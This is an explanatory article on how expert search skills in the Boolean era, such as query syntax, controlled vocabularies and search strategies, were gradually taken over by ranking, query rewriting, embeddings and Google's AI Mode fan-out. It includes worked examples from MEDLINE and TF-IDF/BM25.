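# What happened to expert search skills as engines learned to guess intent

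## What did an expert searcher do in the Boolean era?

Online searching means using a terminal or computer to find documents in a remote database. Almost everyone now does it daily, by typing a few words into a system that works out roughly what they want. From the 1960s to the early 1990s it was mostly specialist work. A search intermediary, usually a librarian with extra training, took a question from a scientist, a doctor or a company, turned it into Boolean queries, and handed back a list of references. Boolean queries join terms with AND, OR and NOT, and split a collection into documents that match and documents that do not. The intermediary also had to do the intent inference, or working out what the person wanted, because the computer only processed the query as typed.

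### The first online services

People first requested computer searches by post. In 1964 the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) launched MEDLARS, a computerised index to medical journals. A librarian filled in a form on a doctor's behalf and posted it to Bethesda, Maryland, where a trained analyst wrote the query. The printout took about three weeks, according to Zipser (1998), in *MEDLINE to PubMed and Beyond*. Roger Summit, who created the Dialog system at the aerospace company Lockheed, told Bjørner and Ardito (2003), in *Online Before the Internet, Part 1*, that queries in those years were on punched cards and the database was on magnetic tape. The computer compared the two one record at a time. Nobody could check a result and try again right away, so a badly chosen term meant waiting another three weeks.

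Online systems removed that wait. Tucker (2021), in *Search Engine Design Perspectives*, reports that Dialog received an engineering award for being, in 1966, the first interactive system to allow "iterative refinement of results". Tucker, who once ran customer training at the company, adds that the back-and-forth refined the question as well as the answer. Lockheed developed Dialog on NASA's file of 300,000 citations and opened it to paying customers in 1972. Its rival, ORBIT, came from the System Development Corporation, a spin-off of the RAND Corporation. In October 1971, NLM used a version of the ORBIT software to put MEDLARS online as MEDLINE. The service began with 22 users and 236 journals, but by June 1972 it was handling 70,000 searches a year, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *MEDLINE Celebrates Its 45th Anniversary!* (2016).

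BRS, the third big general service, grew out of a medical library network run by the State University of New York. When the university decided to close the network in 1976, 23 libraries signed contracts for a successor that did not yet exist, because they could not afford Lockheed's or ORBIT's rates. Jan Egeland, a co-founder, told Bjørner and Ardito (2004) in *Online Before The Internet, Part 7* that the founders borrowed against those contracts and two of their own cars.

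These services mostly held bibliographic records, which listed an article's author, title, journal, subject headings and sometimes an abstract. The articles themselves were on library shelves. Lexis, which Mead Data Central launched in 1973, instead held the full text of court decisions, and lawyers searched it themselves.

### Why preparation paid

At a conference in 1971, Summit and Dick Kollin, who owned a science database called Pandex, argued over whether to charge "by the drop or by the bucket". They decided to charge for time, so customers paid for every minute they were connected, whether or not it produced anything. Summit told Bjørner and Ardito that charges for each citation came only years later.

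The telephone connection also cost money. Zipser puts it at $42 an hour over the teletype network and $27 by direct dialling, until a new data network cut the rate to $6 in 1972. Most terminals printed 10 characters a second, and the fastest printed 30. A reference with its authors, title, journal and headings might run to 300 characters, which took half a minute to print at the slower speed. At that rate, 200 references tied up the line for an hour and 40 minutes.

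Boolean systems also returned results unranked. The best document might be the 3rd or the 190th, so the user had to examine the whole set, as Tenopir (2008) points out in *Online Systems for Information Access and Retrieval*. Ranked retrieval lists documents in order of estimated relevance, which lets a reader start at the top and stop when the results turn poor. F. W. Lancaster, who co-wrote the first textbook on online searching in 1973, argued for ranking, but the commercial services stayed with Boolean logic.

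Because printing was slow, results were unranked and connection time was billed, searchers planned their queries on paper, with the thesaurus open, and dialled in only when the lines were ready to type. Software designers later copied the habit. To save money, the prototype for Grateful Med, NLM's 1986 program for doctors with personal computers, assembled the query before it connected, according to Dorsch, Faughnan and Humphreys in *Grateful Med*. NLM stopped charging by the hour in October 1983. Dialog kept a per-minute option for much longer, and its staff advised that it suited fast, experienced searchers, Information Today reported.

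Intermediaries did the searching partly because of their skill and partly because rules and prices limited who else could do it. NLM at first let only its own analysts search, then admitted medical school librarians and later hospital librarians. MEDLINE required three weeks of training, which a one-person hospital library could hardly spare, and many libraries had to buy a terminal for about $2,000. By Zipser's account, only about 70 hospitals in the country had access after some seven years. The trade editor Marydee Ojala, whom Tenopir quotes, called the online searching of the 1970s "strictly for librarians"; "end user" was the librarians' name for the person on whose behalf they searched. These rules and prices could change without anyone becoming a better or worse searcher. Still, employers treated searching as a real skill. In an interview reproduced on the University of Washington's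 *Roger Summit* page, Summit recalled when job advertisements for librarians began to ask for experience with Dialog.

### Recall and precision

Searchers judged a result by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the collection's relevant documents that the search finds. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant.

Suppose a database holds 50 articles that bear on a question. A narrow query returns 40 records, of which 30 are relevant. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. The searcher then adds synonyms and gets 150 records, of which 45 are relevant. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%. The user gains 15 relevant articles but has to discard 95 more irrelevant ones.

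Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. One missed document can ruin a company checking whether anyone has already patented its invention, while a doctor with a patient in the next room wants three good papers. Anyone can work out precision by reading the results, but not recall, because the results don't show how many relevant articles the search missed.

### Six skills

Experts at the time had little theory of what they were doing. Saracevic, Kantor and colleagues (1988), in *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. I. Background and Methodology*, called online searching "still a professional art", based on loosely stated principles and experience. Their model starts with a user who has a problem, moves through an interview and a search, and ends with the user's judgment of the results. The work in between divides fairly naturally into six skills: clarifying the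 need in an interview, choosing sources, finding the vocabulary, writing the syntax, revising in response to results, and judging what the search has missed and when to stop.

The interview came first because people rarely ask for what they need. They ask for what they think the library can supply, or name a broad subject when they have a narrow problem. Saracevic and colleagues list four things behind a question that affect the search: how well the user has defined the problem, how the user plans to use the information, how much the user already knows, and how much literature the user expects to exist. A user who expects many papers and gets six may distrust even a perfect search. In their experiments, however, the searchers never met the users and worked from the same written question. This was sensible, because the researchers could not otherwise keep conditions equal, but studies designed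 this way don't measure interviewing, one of an expert searcher's main skills.

To choose sources, a searcher had to know what each database covered, how far back it went and how its producers indexed it. There were still few databases. Tenopir gives a count of 301 for 1975, and thinks a searcher in 1973 could conceivably have known the character of every database. As the number grew, Dialog added an index, DIALINDEX, that let a searcher run a query across many databases and see how many hits each one had before paying to enter any of them.

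Choosing search terms was harder, because authors describe the same thing in different words and a Boolean query misses documents that don't contain the words the searcher typed. Database producers dealt with this with a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of subject terms that indexers assign to documents. NLM's list, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), had 8,323 terms when the New York network began to use it in the late 1960s, and an article in MEDLARS carried about ten of them. An article on heart attacks got the heading "Myocardial Infarction" whatever its author had called them, so a searcher who knew the heading could collect such articles with a one-line query. Egeland told Bjørner and Ardito that people who did not know the vocabulary "couldn't find anything".

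The headings also formed a hierarchy, so a searcher could search for a broad term together with all the narrower ones beneath it. Indexers marked some headings as the main subjects of an article, and restricting a query to these could shrink a large set of results in one step. One veteran recalled in the trade magazine Online Searcher how that restriction cut a sceptical client's topic to 27 hits, and called the job "the two-legged Google". New ideas had no heading until the indexers created one, so the searcher instead searched for the authors' own words and added synonyms by hand, the manual form of query expansion.

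The syntax put all this into a form that the computer could execute. Each service had its own commands. The examples here follow Dialog's.

| Device | Example | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| AND | `nurses AND fatigue` | Records that contain both terms |
| OR | `fatigue OR tiredness` | Records that contain either term, or both |
| NOT | `fatigue NOT metal` | Records that contain "fatigue", minus any that contain "metal" |
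| Proximity operator | `drug(3N)error` | Records with the two words within three words of each other, in either order |
| Truncation | `nurs?` | Records with any word that starts with those letters |
| Field code | `fatigue/TI` | Records with the word in the title |
| Subject heading | `medication errors/DE` | Records to which an indexer gave this heading |

Each of these devices can go wrong. The truncated `nurs?` catches nursery as well as nurse, nurses and nursing. NOT is riskier. The example in the table removes papers on cracked aircraft parts, but also a paper on tired metal workers. Dialog processed AND before OR, so `nurses OR doctors AND fatigue` returned every record about nurses, plus the records about tired doctors. The searcher had to put `nurses OR doctors` in brackets. The computer gave no warning of the mistake. It only showed how many records it had found, so a searcher who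 didn't know what number to expect had no way to notice.

The expert's experience showed most in revising a search. In *Information search tactics* (1979), the library scientist Marcia Bates tried to write that experience down. She named 29 moves that a searcher can make to further a search, in four groups. AcaWiki's *Information search tactics* lists them all. Some keep the search on track. For example, the searcher corrects spellings and facts, weighs the cost of a next step against its likely benefit, and records promising paths not yet explored. Others help the searcher find a way through the sources. One of these, which Bates named "Bibble", is to look for a bibliography that somebody else has already compiled.

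The tactics for formulating a query correspond closely to the Boolean operators. "Exhaust" means including every element of the question, which adds ANDs and shrinks the set of results, while "Reduce" means dropping elements so that the set grows. "Parallel" adds synonyms with OR, "Pinpoint" removes them, and "Block" excludes terms with NOT. The remaining tactics deal with single terms. A searcher can move to a broader, narrower or related term, or to an opposite one, since a paper on job satisfaction may be what a person asking about dissatisfaction needs. "Trace" means looking through records already found for better terms. Bates (1979), in *Idea Tactics*, added 17 more tactics for a searcher who has run out of ideas.

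The names were meant for teaching and practical use. They show how many choices a search involved, but they are not evidence that those choices worked. Saracevic and colleagues observed that most accounts of searching, including Bates's, came from watching professionals or from wanting to help them improve, and that remarkably few had been tested scientifically.

The machine helped least with the last skill, knowing when to stop. A searcher could notice that new terms brought in only records already seen, or that a paper the user knew about had not turned up. The searcher also had to judge whether another ten minutes online was likely to find anything that would change what the user did next.

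### Four standard methods

Searchers had to combine individual tactics into a search strategy, the full recorded sequence of queries for one question. In a 1982 article in the magazine *ONLINE*, Donald Hawkins and Robert Wagers described four ways to build one. Marydee Ojala recalled the article in Online Searcher's *Everything Old Is New Again* (2016), where she called it still sound and complained that librarians keep reinventing its terms.

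In the building-blocks method, the searcher splits the question into concepts, joins the synonyms and subject headings for each concept with OR, and then joins the blocks with AND. The method is orderly and easy to prepare offline, and a colleague can check it line by line. But each added block also removes relevant records, because some authors never mention a concept they take for granted.

In successive fractions, the searcher starts with one large set and narrows it step by step, by a further concept, a date or a language, until it is small enough to read. This suits a question with one firm concept and several vague ones, because the searcher can stop early and leave the vague ones out. Ojala singles out the related advice to search the most specific element first. If a rare drug has only 30 records, the searcher can print them all without typing the rest of the strategy.

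Citation pearl growing starts with a document known to be relevant. The searcher uses its headings and wording in a new query, picks the best results and repeats the process with those. The searcher needs little advance knowledge of the vocabulary, but the method takes time online, and a search that starts from one paper can remain limited to that paper's circle of authors and terms.

Searchers used interactive scanning for unfamiliar subjects. They retrieved a broad set of results, read a sample to learn the field's terminology, and only then wrote a proper query. This was the expensive option when services charged for time online, because searchers paid for the time they spent learning.

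Searchers mixed these methods in practice, and nobody in this period settled which worked best. Tyagi (1997), in *Online Searching*, compared building blocks with pearl growing and found pearl growing better, both when precision mattered more and when precision and recall counted equally. This was a case study, and its result may reflect the questions chosen as much as the methods.

### One question, start to finish

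The following example search is set in a hospital library in the mid-1980s. The question and hit counts are invented, and the syntax is simplified from Dialog's.

A nursing manager asks for "anything on night shifts". In the interview, the searcher learns that the manager is writing a proposal to change the rota, and that his director will want evidence that tired nurses make more mistakes with drugs. He can read only English, and he leaves copies of two articles he already has. The interview has narrowed the request from a subject with thousands of papers to a question with two main concepts, medication errors and working hours, and a possible third, nurses. The searcher chooses MEDLINE, looks up the headings in the printed MeSH, writes out a block of search terms for each main concept, and dials in.

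1. `MEDICATION ERRORS/DE`: 412
2. `(MEDICATION? OR DRUG?)(3N)(ERROR? OR MISTAKE?)/TI,AB`: 655
3. `S1 OR S2`: 820
4. `WORK SCHEDULE TOLERANCE/DE`: 690
5. `(NIGHT? OR ROTAT?)(2N)SHIFT?/TI,AB`: 940
6. `S4 OR S5`: 1,310
7. `S3 AND S6`: 14

Line 1 uses the official heading, and line 2 searches titles and abstracts for the authors' own words. The two add up to 1,067, but line 3 comes to 820, so 247 records are in both. That leaves 165 that only the heading catches and 408 that only the words catch, so neither line would have been enough alone. Some of the 408 will be irrelevant, such as papers on drugs for inborn errors of metabolism, but they do no harm here unless they also mention shifts. Lines 4 to 6 show the same pattern for working hours, with an overlap of 320.

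Line 7 finds only 14 articles, suspiciously few for a subject that hospitals worry about, and only one of the manager's two articles is among them. The searcher looks up the other by author and sees that the indexer chose the heading "Fatigue" and that the title mentions 12-hour shifts but not nights or rotation. Using terms from a known relevant record to repair the search in this way is called pearl growing.

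8. `FATIGUE/DE OR SLEEP DEPRIVATION/DE`: 3,900
9. `(LONG? OR EXTENDED OR 12)(3N)HOUR?/TI,AB`: 21,400
10. `(LONG? OR EXTENDED OR 12)(W)HOUR?(W)(SHIFT? OR DUTY)/TI,AB`: 260
11. `S6 OR S8 OR S10`: 5,120
12. `S3 AND S11`: 47

Line 8 is large, as expected for a heading that covers every kind of tiredness. Line 9 is far too large for a phrase about working hours, and the searcher can tell why without printing any records. It matches every laboratory study that measured something 12 hours after an injection. Line 10 requires the words to be adjacent and in order, which cuts the count to 260. Line 11, the rebuilt block, would take about 14 hours to print at 30 characters a second, but the searcher needs only its overlap with medication errors. Line 12 has 47 records, including both of the manager's articles.

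13. `S12 AND NURS?`: 31
14. `S12 NOT S13`: 16
15. `(INCIDENT(W)REPORT? AND S11) NOT S12`: 6
16. `S12 AND LA=ENGLISH`: 39

The manager did ask about nurses, and requiring a term for them, as in line 13, would save him some reading. The searcher first checks line 14, which lists the 16 titles that this would exclude. Three are relevant but use "ward staff" or "hospital personnel" instead. To keep those three, the searcher leaves nurses out of the strategy and accepts the 13 useless records. In line 15 the searcher tries one more synonym for errors and looks only at the six records it would add. None is useful, which is a reason to stop adding synonyms. The language limit in line 16 leaves 39 records, which take six and a half minutes to print.

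The manager marks 24 of the 39 records as relevant, so precision is 62%. Recall is unknown. The final search found both of his articles, but the searcher had used one of them to fix the query, so only the other tests recall. If a paper used only the phrase "wrong doses" and the indexer chose a heading that is not in line 1, it may well be among the 5,120 records in line 11, but it is not in line 3, so it cannot be among the 39.

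## How did engines learn to guess what a searcher means?

Boolean search rejects near misses, such as the article about "wrong doses" in the nursing example. *Automatic Assignment of Soft Boolean Operators* (Salton and Voorhees, 1985) points out that a query for A AND B AND C rejects a document with two of the three terms just as it rejects a document with none. From the 1970s onwards, researchers and then companies replaced these yes-or-no tests with estimates, each of which took over a decision that searchers used to make.

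### Weighting words

In 1972 Karen Spärck Jones, an information retrieval researcher at Cambridge, proposed that a search system should give rare words more weight than common ones. If half the documents in a collection contain "hospital", the word does little to tell them apart. Gerard Salton's group at Cornell University combined this idea with a second clue, how often a word occurs in the document itself. The result is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". One common form is:

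`weight = tf × log2(N / df)`

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query words in it.

Suppose a hospital has a file of 1,024 short notices, and somebody types `medication errors night shift`. If singulars and plurals count together, "medication" occurs in 16 notices, "error" in 64, "shift" in 128 and "night" in 256. Since 1,024 divided by 16 is 64, or 2 to the power of 6, each occurrence of "medication" is worth 6 points. By the same sum, "error" is worth 4, "shift" 3 and "night" 2. Three of the notices read:

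- A: "Medication errors by length of shift: tired nurses make more medication errors"
- B: "Staff news: night bus times, a shift in parking rules, medication store moved, error in last issue"
- C: "Night shift pay: what night staff earn and how night rates are set"

| Notice | medication (6) | error (4) | shift (3) | night (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 + 8 + 3 = 23 |
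| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

A strict Boolean AND of the four words returns only B, which is useless. It excludes A because A doesn't contain "night". An expert would have anticipated this and either joined "night" to alternatives with OR or left it out. If the engine weights the words instead, A ranks first and the searcher doesn't have to decide which words to require.

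Weighting also makes mistakes. A notice that said "medication" four times and had none of the other words would score 24 and beat A. BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues at City University in London developed in the early 1990s, reduces the benefit of repetition. It replaces tf with:

`tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × L)`

L is 1 for a document of average length and larger for a longer one, so long documents gain less from containing many words. The constant k is often 1.2. If all the notices are of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two as 1.38 and four as 1.69. With the same rarity weights, A now scores 16.8, B still scores 15, and the notice that repeats "medication" drops to 10.2. The librarian Tay writes in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* that BM25 still underpins the ranking in most library databases. BM25 counts words and has no information about what they mean.

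Salton and Voorhees made AND and OR less strict by adding a number, p, to each operator. At the strictest setting, where p is infinite, a document that contains one of two equally weighted terms scores 0 for AND and 1 for OR, as in an ordinary Boolean system. When p is 2, it scores 0.29 for AND and 0.71 for OR. When p is 1, it scores 0.5 for both, and the operators no longer differ. One query in their test collection of 1,460 documents required the word "retrieval", which a relevant document did not have in its title or abstract. The strict version excluded the document, while the version with weighted terms and a p of 2 ranked it second.

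Statistical systems could also automate pearl growing through relevance feedback, in which the user judges the results and the system chooses the search words. *Natural language processing for information retrieval* (Lewis and Sparck Jones, 1996) gives the example of a query for a cheap method for prefabricated housing. The system weights "cheap" at 25, "method" at 5, "prefabricated" at 30 and "housing" at 20. If the user marks a result as relevant, the system raises the weights of the query words in it and may add other words from it, such as "unit" and "construct". The search can then find a document that says "unit construction", even if the user would never have thought of the phrase.

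Few searchers could use these methods at work. Lewis and Sparck Jones wrote that many systems in the mid-1990s still required Boolean logic or some other confusing syntax, and that relevance feedback was rare. Researchers had tested the methods on at most 30,000 documents, usually titles and abstracts, while commercial services held hundreds of thousands.

### WIN, TARGET and FREESTYLE

Between 1992 and 1994, three of the big commercial services added a ranked alternative to Boolean search, which brought ranking to people who searched for a living. According to Tenopir and Cahn (1994), in *DIALOG and Mead Join the Relevance Ranks*, the first service to offer ranking was Congressional Quarterly's Washington Alert, which had used a ranking engine since 1989.

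The legal service Westlaw introduced WIN, short for "Westlaw Is Natural", in the autumn of 1992. WIN used InQuery, an engine from the University of Massachusetts research centre CIIR. Dialog had worked on and off for years on an option that ranked results, and WIN's success persuaded it to finish it. Dialog opened the option, called TARGET, to all its users in December 1993. Mead Data Central followed in early 1994 with FREESTYLE, for its Lexis legal and Nexis news services.

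A lawyer could ask WIN, in an ordinary sentence, what duty the government has to warn military personnel about radiation. TARGET, by contrast, needed something like this:

`government? obligation warn? ('military personnel' soldier? sailor?) expos? *radiation`

The searcher no longer had to write AND and OR but still had to group synonyms in brackets, truncate words with question marks, and mark compulsory words with an asterisk.

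| Task | WIN | TARGET | FREESTYLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a full sentence | Automatic | Not available | Automatic removal of common words |
| Word endings | Automatic | Searcher marks them | Automatic for plurals only |
| Phrases | Automatic for legal phrases | Searcher marks them | Automatic for over 300,000 phrases |
| Synonyms | Legal thesaurus | Searcher types them | Thesaurus, if the searcher opens it |

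The differences partly reflected the services' customers and subject matter. Dialog's customers were experienced searchers who wanted control, while Mead was aiming at beginners. Westlaw covered only law, so it could build a thesaurus of legal terms, but Dialog would have needed one for every subject from chemistry to business news. Mead had a general thesaurus but chose not to apply it automatically, because a word such as "strike" or "plant" has several meanings. A Mead spokesperson told Tenopir and Cahn that the company would wait until software could work out parts of speech, "and that's a long way off".

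TARGET displayed up to 50 records, and most searches reached that limit because a record needed only one matching word to qualify. In a search on the effect of PCBs, a group of industrial pollutants, on fish, both TARGET and FREESTYLE returned many articles that were only about PCBs or only about fishing, and some ranked above articles about both. A search on electromagnetic fields began with three articles about the British rock group EMF. The searcher could fix the PCB search by marking both terms as compulsory, which in effect restored the AND operator.

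Mead let searchers see how the system had handled their terms. The command WHERE showed which documents contained each term, and WHY showed how much weight the system had given it. Tenopir and Cahn reported that experienced searchers liked these commands because they helped them decide whether to change strategy, return to Boolean searching or try another database.

Boolean search stayed available on all three services, but the plain-language option gradually became the normal way in. Westlaw's trainers were already teaching WIN first to new users by 1994. When the company launched WestlawNext in 2010, users could type a general request as they would in a web search engine, according to Jinfo's *Revolution or evolution in legal research?*

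### Links, clicks and rewritten queries at Google

Web search engines, unlike Dialog, had to deal with spam. Anyone could publish a page and repeat a popular word on it hundreds of times to rank higher in engines that counted words. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described an engine called Google that also used the links between pages. Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation and gives it more weight if the page it comes from is itself highly recommended. Each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links therefore adds 1.7 to the score of each page it links to. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

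Intermediaries used to choose a trustworthy source before typing a query. PageRank roughly automated that choice for the whole web. It measures popularity among people who make web pages rather than accuracy, and people soon learned to build links to raise their scores.

Clicks gave engines a second kind of recommendation, from searchers. If many people skip the first result for a query and click the third, the third may be the better answer. The engine has to allow for people clicking on top results partly because they are at the top. Google said little about its use of clicks until the US government's antitrust case. In October 2023, Pandu Nayak, one of its vice-presidents for search, testified about Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of users' clicks to help rank pages. Searchers used to read a sample of results and revise the query themselves. With click data, an engine can reuse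 the judgments of people who searched for the same thing before.

Google also began to change the query itself. Its spelling correction compares what someone typed with similar queries that other people type more often. At first it suggested corrections with "Did you mean". Later, when confidence in a correction was high, it searched for the corrected version straight away and offered a link back to the original. In 2003 Google added stemming, which matches words with different endings, such as "run" and "running". Dialog searchers had done this themselves by choosing where to cut a word and typing a question mark there.

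Engines then began to match synonyms of the words a searcher typed. In a company blog post in January 2010, the Google engineer Steven Baker wrote that synonyms affected 70% of searches in the more than 100 languages that Google supported. Google derived the synonyms by analysing large numbers of web pages and past searches, and chose them according to the surrounding words. Baker reported one truly bad synonym for every 50 queries that synonyms significantly improved. That ratio is good for the average user, but it relied on Google's own judgement, and a user who got a bad synonym had no reason to know about the 50 improved queries. Baker added that anyone could turn a synonym off by putting a plus sign before the word or by using quotation marks.

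Personalisation made the results depend on the person as well as the words. In December 2009 Google extended it to people who had not signed in, using up to 180 days of searches and clicks linked to a cookie in their browser. This history was a crude substitute for part of the librarian's interview. Personalisation also meant two people could type the same query on the same day and get different results.

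Google dropped the plus sign operator in October 2011, a few months after it launched the social network Google+. People who wanted a word exactly as typed now had to put it in quotation marks. In a post that November, Google said that fewer than 0.5% of searches had used the plus sign, and that two thirds of those had used it incorrectly. The same post announced a replacement for people who had complained, a setting called Verbatim. Verbatim turned off several things that Google was by then doing in ordinary searches. Google corrected spelling, took account of sites the user had visited, added synonyms and related terms, matched words with the same stem, and treated some words as optional.

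In 2013 Google also withdrew the tilde operator, which searched for synonyms of a word. It had little purpose once Google included synonyms automatically. The minus sign, OR and quotation marks survived, so users could still exclude a word or insist on one. But Google now included variations of a word unless the user opted out, whereas searchers in the Boolean era had to ask for each one.

Until then, Google's rewriting mostly handled words and short phrases. Neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of text, let Google use whole sentences. Google later described RankBrain, introduced in 2015, as the first deep learning system in its search engine. RankBrain helps connect a description with a concept the user hasn't named. For example, someone who asks for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain can get pages about apex predators.

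BERT, a language model that Google added to its search engine in October 2019, interprets words in relation to the rest of the sentence. Nayak's announcement gave the example "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Google had previously returned pages for Americans who wanted to visit Brazil. With BERT, it took account of the word "to", and the top result was for Brazilians visiting the United States. Nayak expected BERT to affect one in ten English searches in the US. He also said that people had got used to typing strings of keywords they thought Google would understand, when they would naturally ask a question. Deciding which words to leave out was one of the last parts of writing a query that ordinary users still did themselves, and Google was now encouraging them to stop.

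### PubMed's visible rewriting

Google has never published its full ranking method, so outsiders know about it from blog posts and court testimony. NLM has documented in much more detail the methods behind PubMed, its free search site for MEDLINE and other biomedical records. PubMed also shows how the same ideas work with a controlled vocabulary.

When a user types words without any field codes, PubMed applies automatic term mapping. It looks for the words first in a table of subjects that includes MeSH headings and their synonyms, then in a list of journals, and then in a list of authors. If it can't match a whole phrase, it tries shorter parts. A search for `heart attack` becomes, in simplified form:

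`"myocardial infarction"[MeSH Terms] OR "myocardial infarction"[All Fields] OR "heart attack"[All Fields]`

The expanded query is close to what an intermediary would have written after looking up the heading in the printed MeSH. Users benefit from the headings without knowing that they exist. Tay considers this good query expansion because the synonyms come from a vocabulary that specialists have maintained for decades. PubMed's records also lack the full text of articles, so an added synonym is less likely to match a passing mention.

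PubMed displays the translated query under "Search Details", where the user can check and edit it. Putting a phrase in quotation marks or truncating a word switches the mapping off, so a user who adds quotation marks to exclude unwanted variants may unintentionally lose the heading too.

Adding synonyms makes the list of results longer, so its order matters more. Since 2017 PubMed has offered a sort order called Best Match, which first scores all the matching records with a BM25-type formula, then re-ranks the top 500 with a machine-learning method called LambdaMART. LambdaMART combines many small decision trees, each of which adjusts a record's score based on features such as its age, its type and where the query words appear. NLM trained it on earlier users' clicks, so records like the ones they clicked on tend to move up.

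The second stage can move a record from 400th place to 3rd, but a record in 501st place stays where it is. A patient user can still reach that record by paging through the results or sorting them by date. In practice, PubMed has taken over two decisions from the user, which synonyms to include and which records to look at first. It provides a written account of the first decision, but no comparably simple account of the second.

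### Matching without shared words

Synonym lists and headings require a person or program to link two expressions in advance, but embeddings do not. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, that represents the meaning of a text. A neural network produces it after training on examples of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers. The training adjusts the network until related texts get similar lists, whether or not they share any words.

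As a simplified example, suppose the network gives "heart attack" the numbers (0.9, 0.1), "myocardial infarction" (0.8, 0.2) and "the heart of the city" (0.2, 0.9). Each phrase's numbers define an arrow from the origin of a graph. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.99 for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" but 0.32 for "heart attack" and "the heart of the city", even though only the second pair shares a word.

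The search engine calculates embeddings for all its documents in advance. When a query arrives, it calculates the query's embedding and looks for the documents with the nearest embeddings. The user no longer has to guess the author's vocabulary. For example, an article on "wrong doses" would probably be close to a query about medication errors.

Searching with embeddings requires the provider to process every document, and to process them all again when it changes the model. Tay gives the example of a library index with more than five billion records. Many providers therefore use embeddings only to reorder a short list. The library tool Primo Research Assistant retrieves 30 records by conventional means and re-ranks those, so it leaves out a document that the conventional search ranked 31st. Scopus AI, which searches the research database Scopus, can combine results from keywords and embeddings.

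Keyword search also remains better for some tasks. Zhou and Bishtawi, who tested four AI research tools for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen in January 2026, found that traditional search worked better for exact titles, phrases and chemical formulas. They used two language models to grade the answers, so the scores are rough, but the finding is plausible. A system that compares overall meaning can rate two product codes that differ by one digit as very similar, even though the user wants only one of them.

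A Boolean search for something the collection doesn't contain returns nothing, but in an embedding search some document is always nearest to the query. Unless the provider sets a minimum similarity, the user gets a full page of results whether or not any are relevant.

### Splitting one question into many queries

Search engines next began to split one question into several queries. Google's AI Mode, introduced as an experiment in March 2025, answers with generated text and links instead of a ranked list. It uses a technique that Google calls query fan-out, in which a language model writes a set of related queries, sends them all to the search engine at once, and writes an answer from the pages that come back. PPC Land's *ai mode*, a trade guide, repeats Google's example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search separately for the best herbicides, ways to remove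 weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

A fan-out splits a question into parts, as a Boolean search did, but it runs separate searches that each add material, whereas each building block of a Boolean search narrowed the results. The model selects which aspects of the question to search for, and then which of the retrieved pages to use in the answer. For example, a lawn owner with a dog may care most about which herbicides are safe for pets. If the owner doesn't mention the dog and none of the queries covers pets, the answer may well omit pet safety.

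Google has not disclosed how many queries a typical question produces. Nick Fox, who oversees search at Google, has said that a request can set off tens, hundreds or even thousands. Outsiders' estimates range from 8 to 12, according to Search Engine Journal. *Initial Research*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested Google's Gemini 3 model and found an average of 10.7 queries per prompt, with 6.7 words in each. About a fifth contained a year, and about a quarter included a brand name. The agency's data showed no monthly searches for 95% of the queries, so the model was mostly writing queries that people don't type.

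Google changed AI Mode several times in 2026. In May it redesigned the search box, which Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes as "designed to anticipate your intent". The box suggests ways to complete a question and also accepts images, files and browser tabs. Users in nearly 200 countries can let AI Mode draw on their Gmail and Google Photos, which gives it far more information for guessing intent than a history of clicks does. On November 12 Google made a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode for everyone, and also used it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of ordinary results (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). On December 3 it gave paying subscribers the option of a stronger model, Gemini 4 Neon (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*).

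Google presented Hydrogen as a further step in guessing what people mean. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) summarises the company's announcement, which promised better handling of multi-part questions, very specific requests and hard-to-decipher typing errors. Google also said the model would improve fan-out and so lead people to a broader range of sites. Sood (2026) writes in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers and better* that users can therefore be less careful about phrasing. The November reports contain no measurements of how often the guesses are right.

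How much people use AI Mode is also unclear. Google reported more than a billion monthly users in May 2026, but the data company Datos put AI Mode below 0.2% of US desktop search activity in the first quarter. PPC Land notes that the two figures measure different things. A person who tries AI Mode once in a month counts as a user, and the Datos figure leaves out phones.

AI Mode sometimes shows users a clarifying question instead of guessing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Fan-Out Prompts To Narrow Your Query* (2026) shows an example from January 2026, in which a user shopping for gaming equipment got the question "What type of games will you primarily be playing?" with four answers to choose from. By September, Google was testing questions that let users tick several answers, along with an option to refine the query, according to *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options*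 (Schwartz, 2026). These questions reproduce a small part of the librarian's interview, in which the librarian could also ask what the search was for and notice when the answer didn't fit the request.

### Errors that users can and can't see

Old systems often failed in obvious ways. Someone who types a whole sentence into a strict Boolean database may get no results, and Tay observes that many such users quickly switch to keywords. Getting 20,000 results is just as clear a sign of failure, as is finding three articles about a rock group at the top of a search on electromagnetic fields. Even if users don't know what went wrong, they can tell that something did and try again.

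A rewritten query can fail without the user noticing. The system may drop a word, choose the wrong sense of it or replace it with a near-synonym, and then return good documents about a slightly different question. The better the system is at finding pages that look relevant, the harder the mistake is to detect. Even the early ranked services had this problem to some degree. TARGET searched only the current and previous year by default in many databases, and it usually returned its full 50 records however poor the match. A newcomer could easily mistake 50 recent articles for the whole literature.

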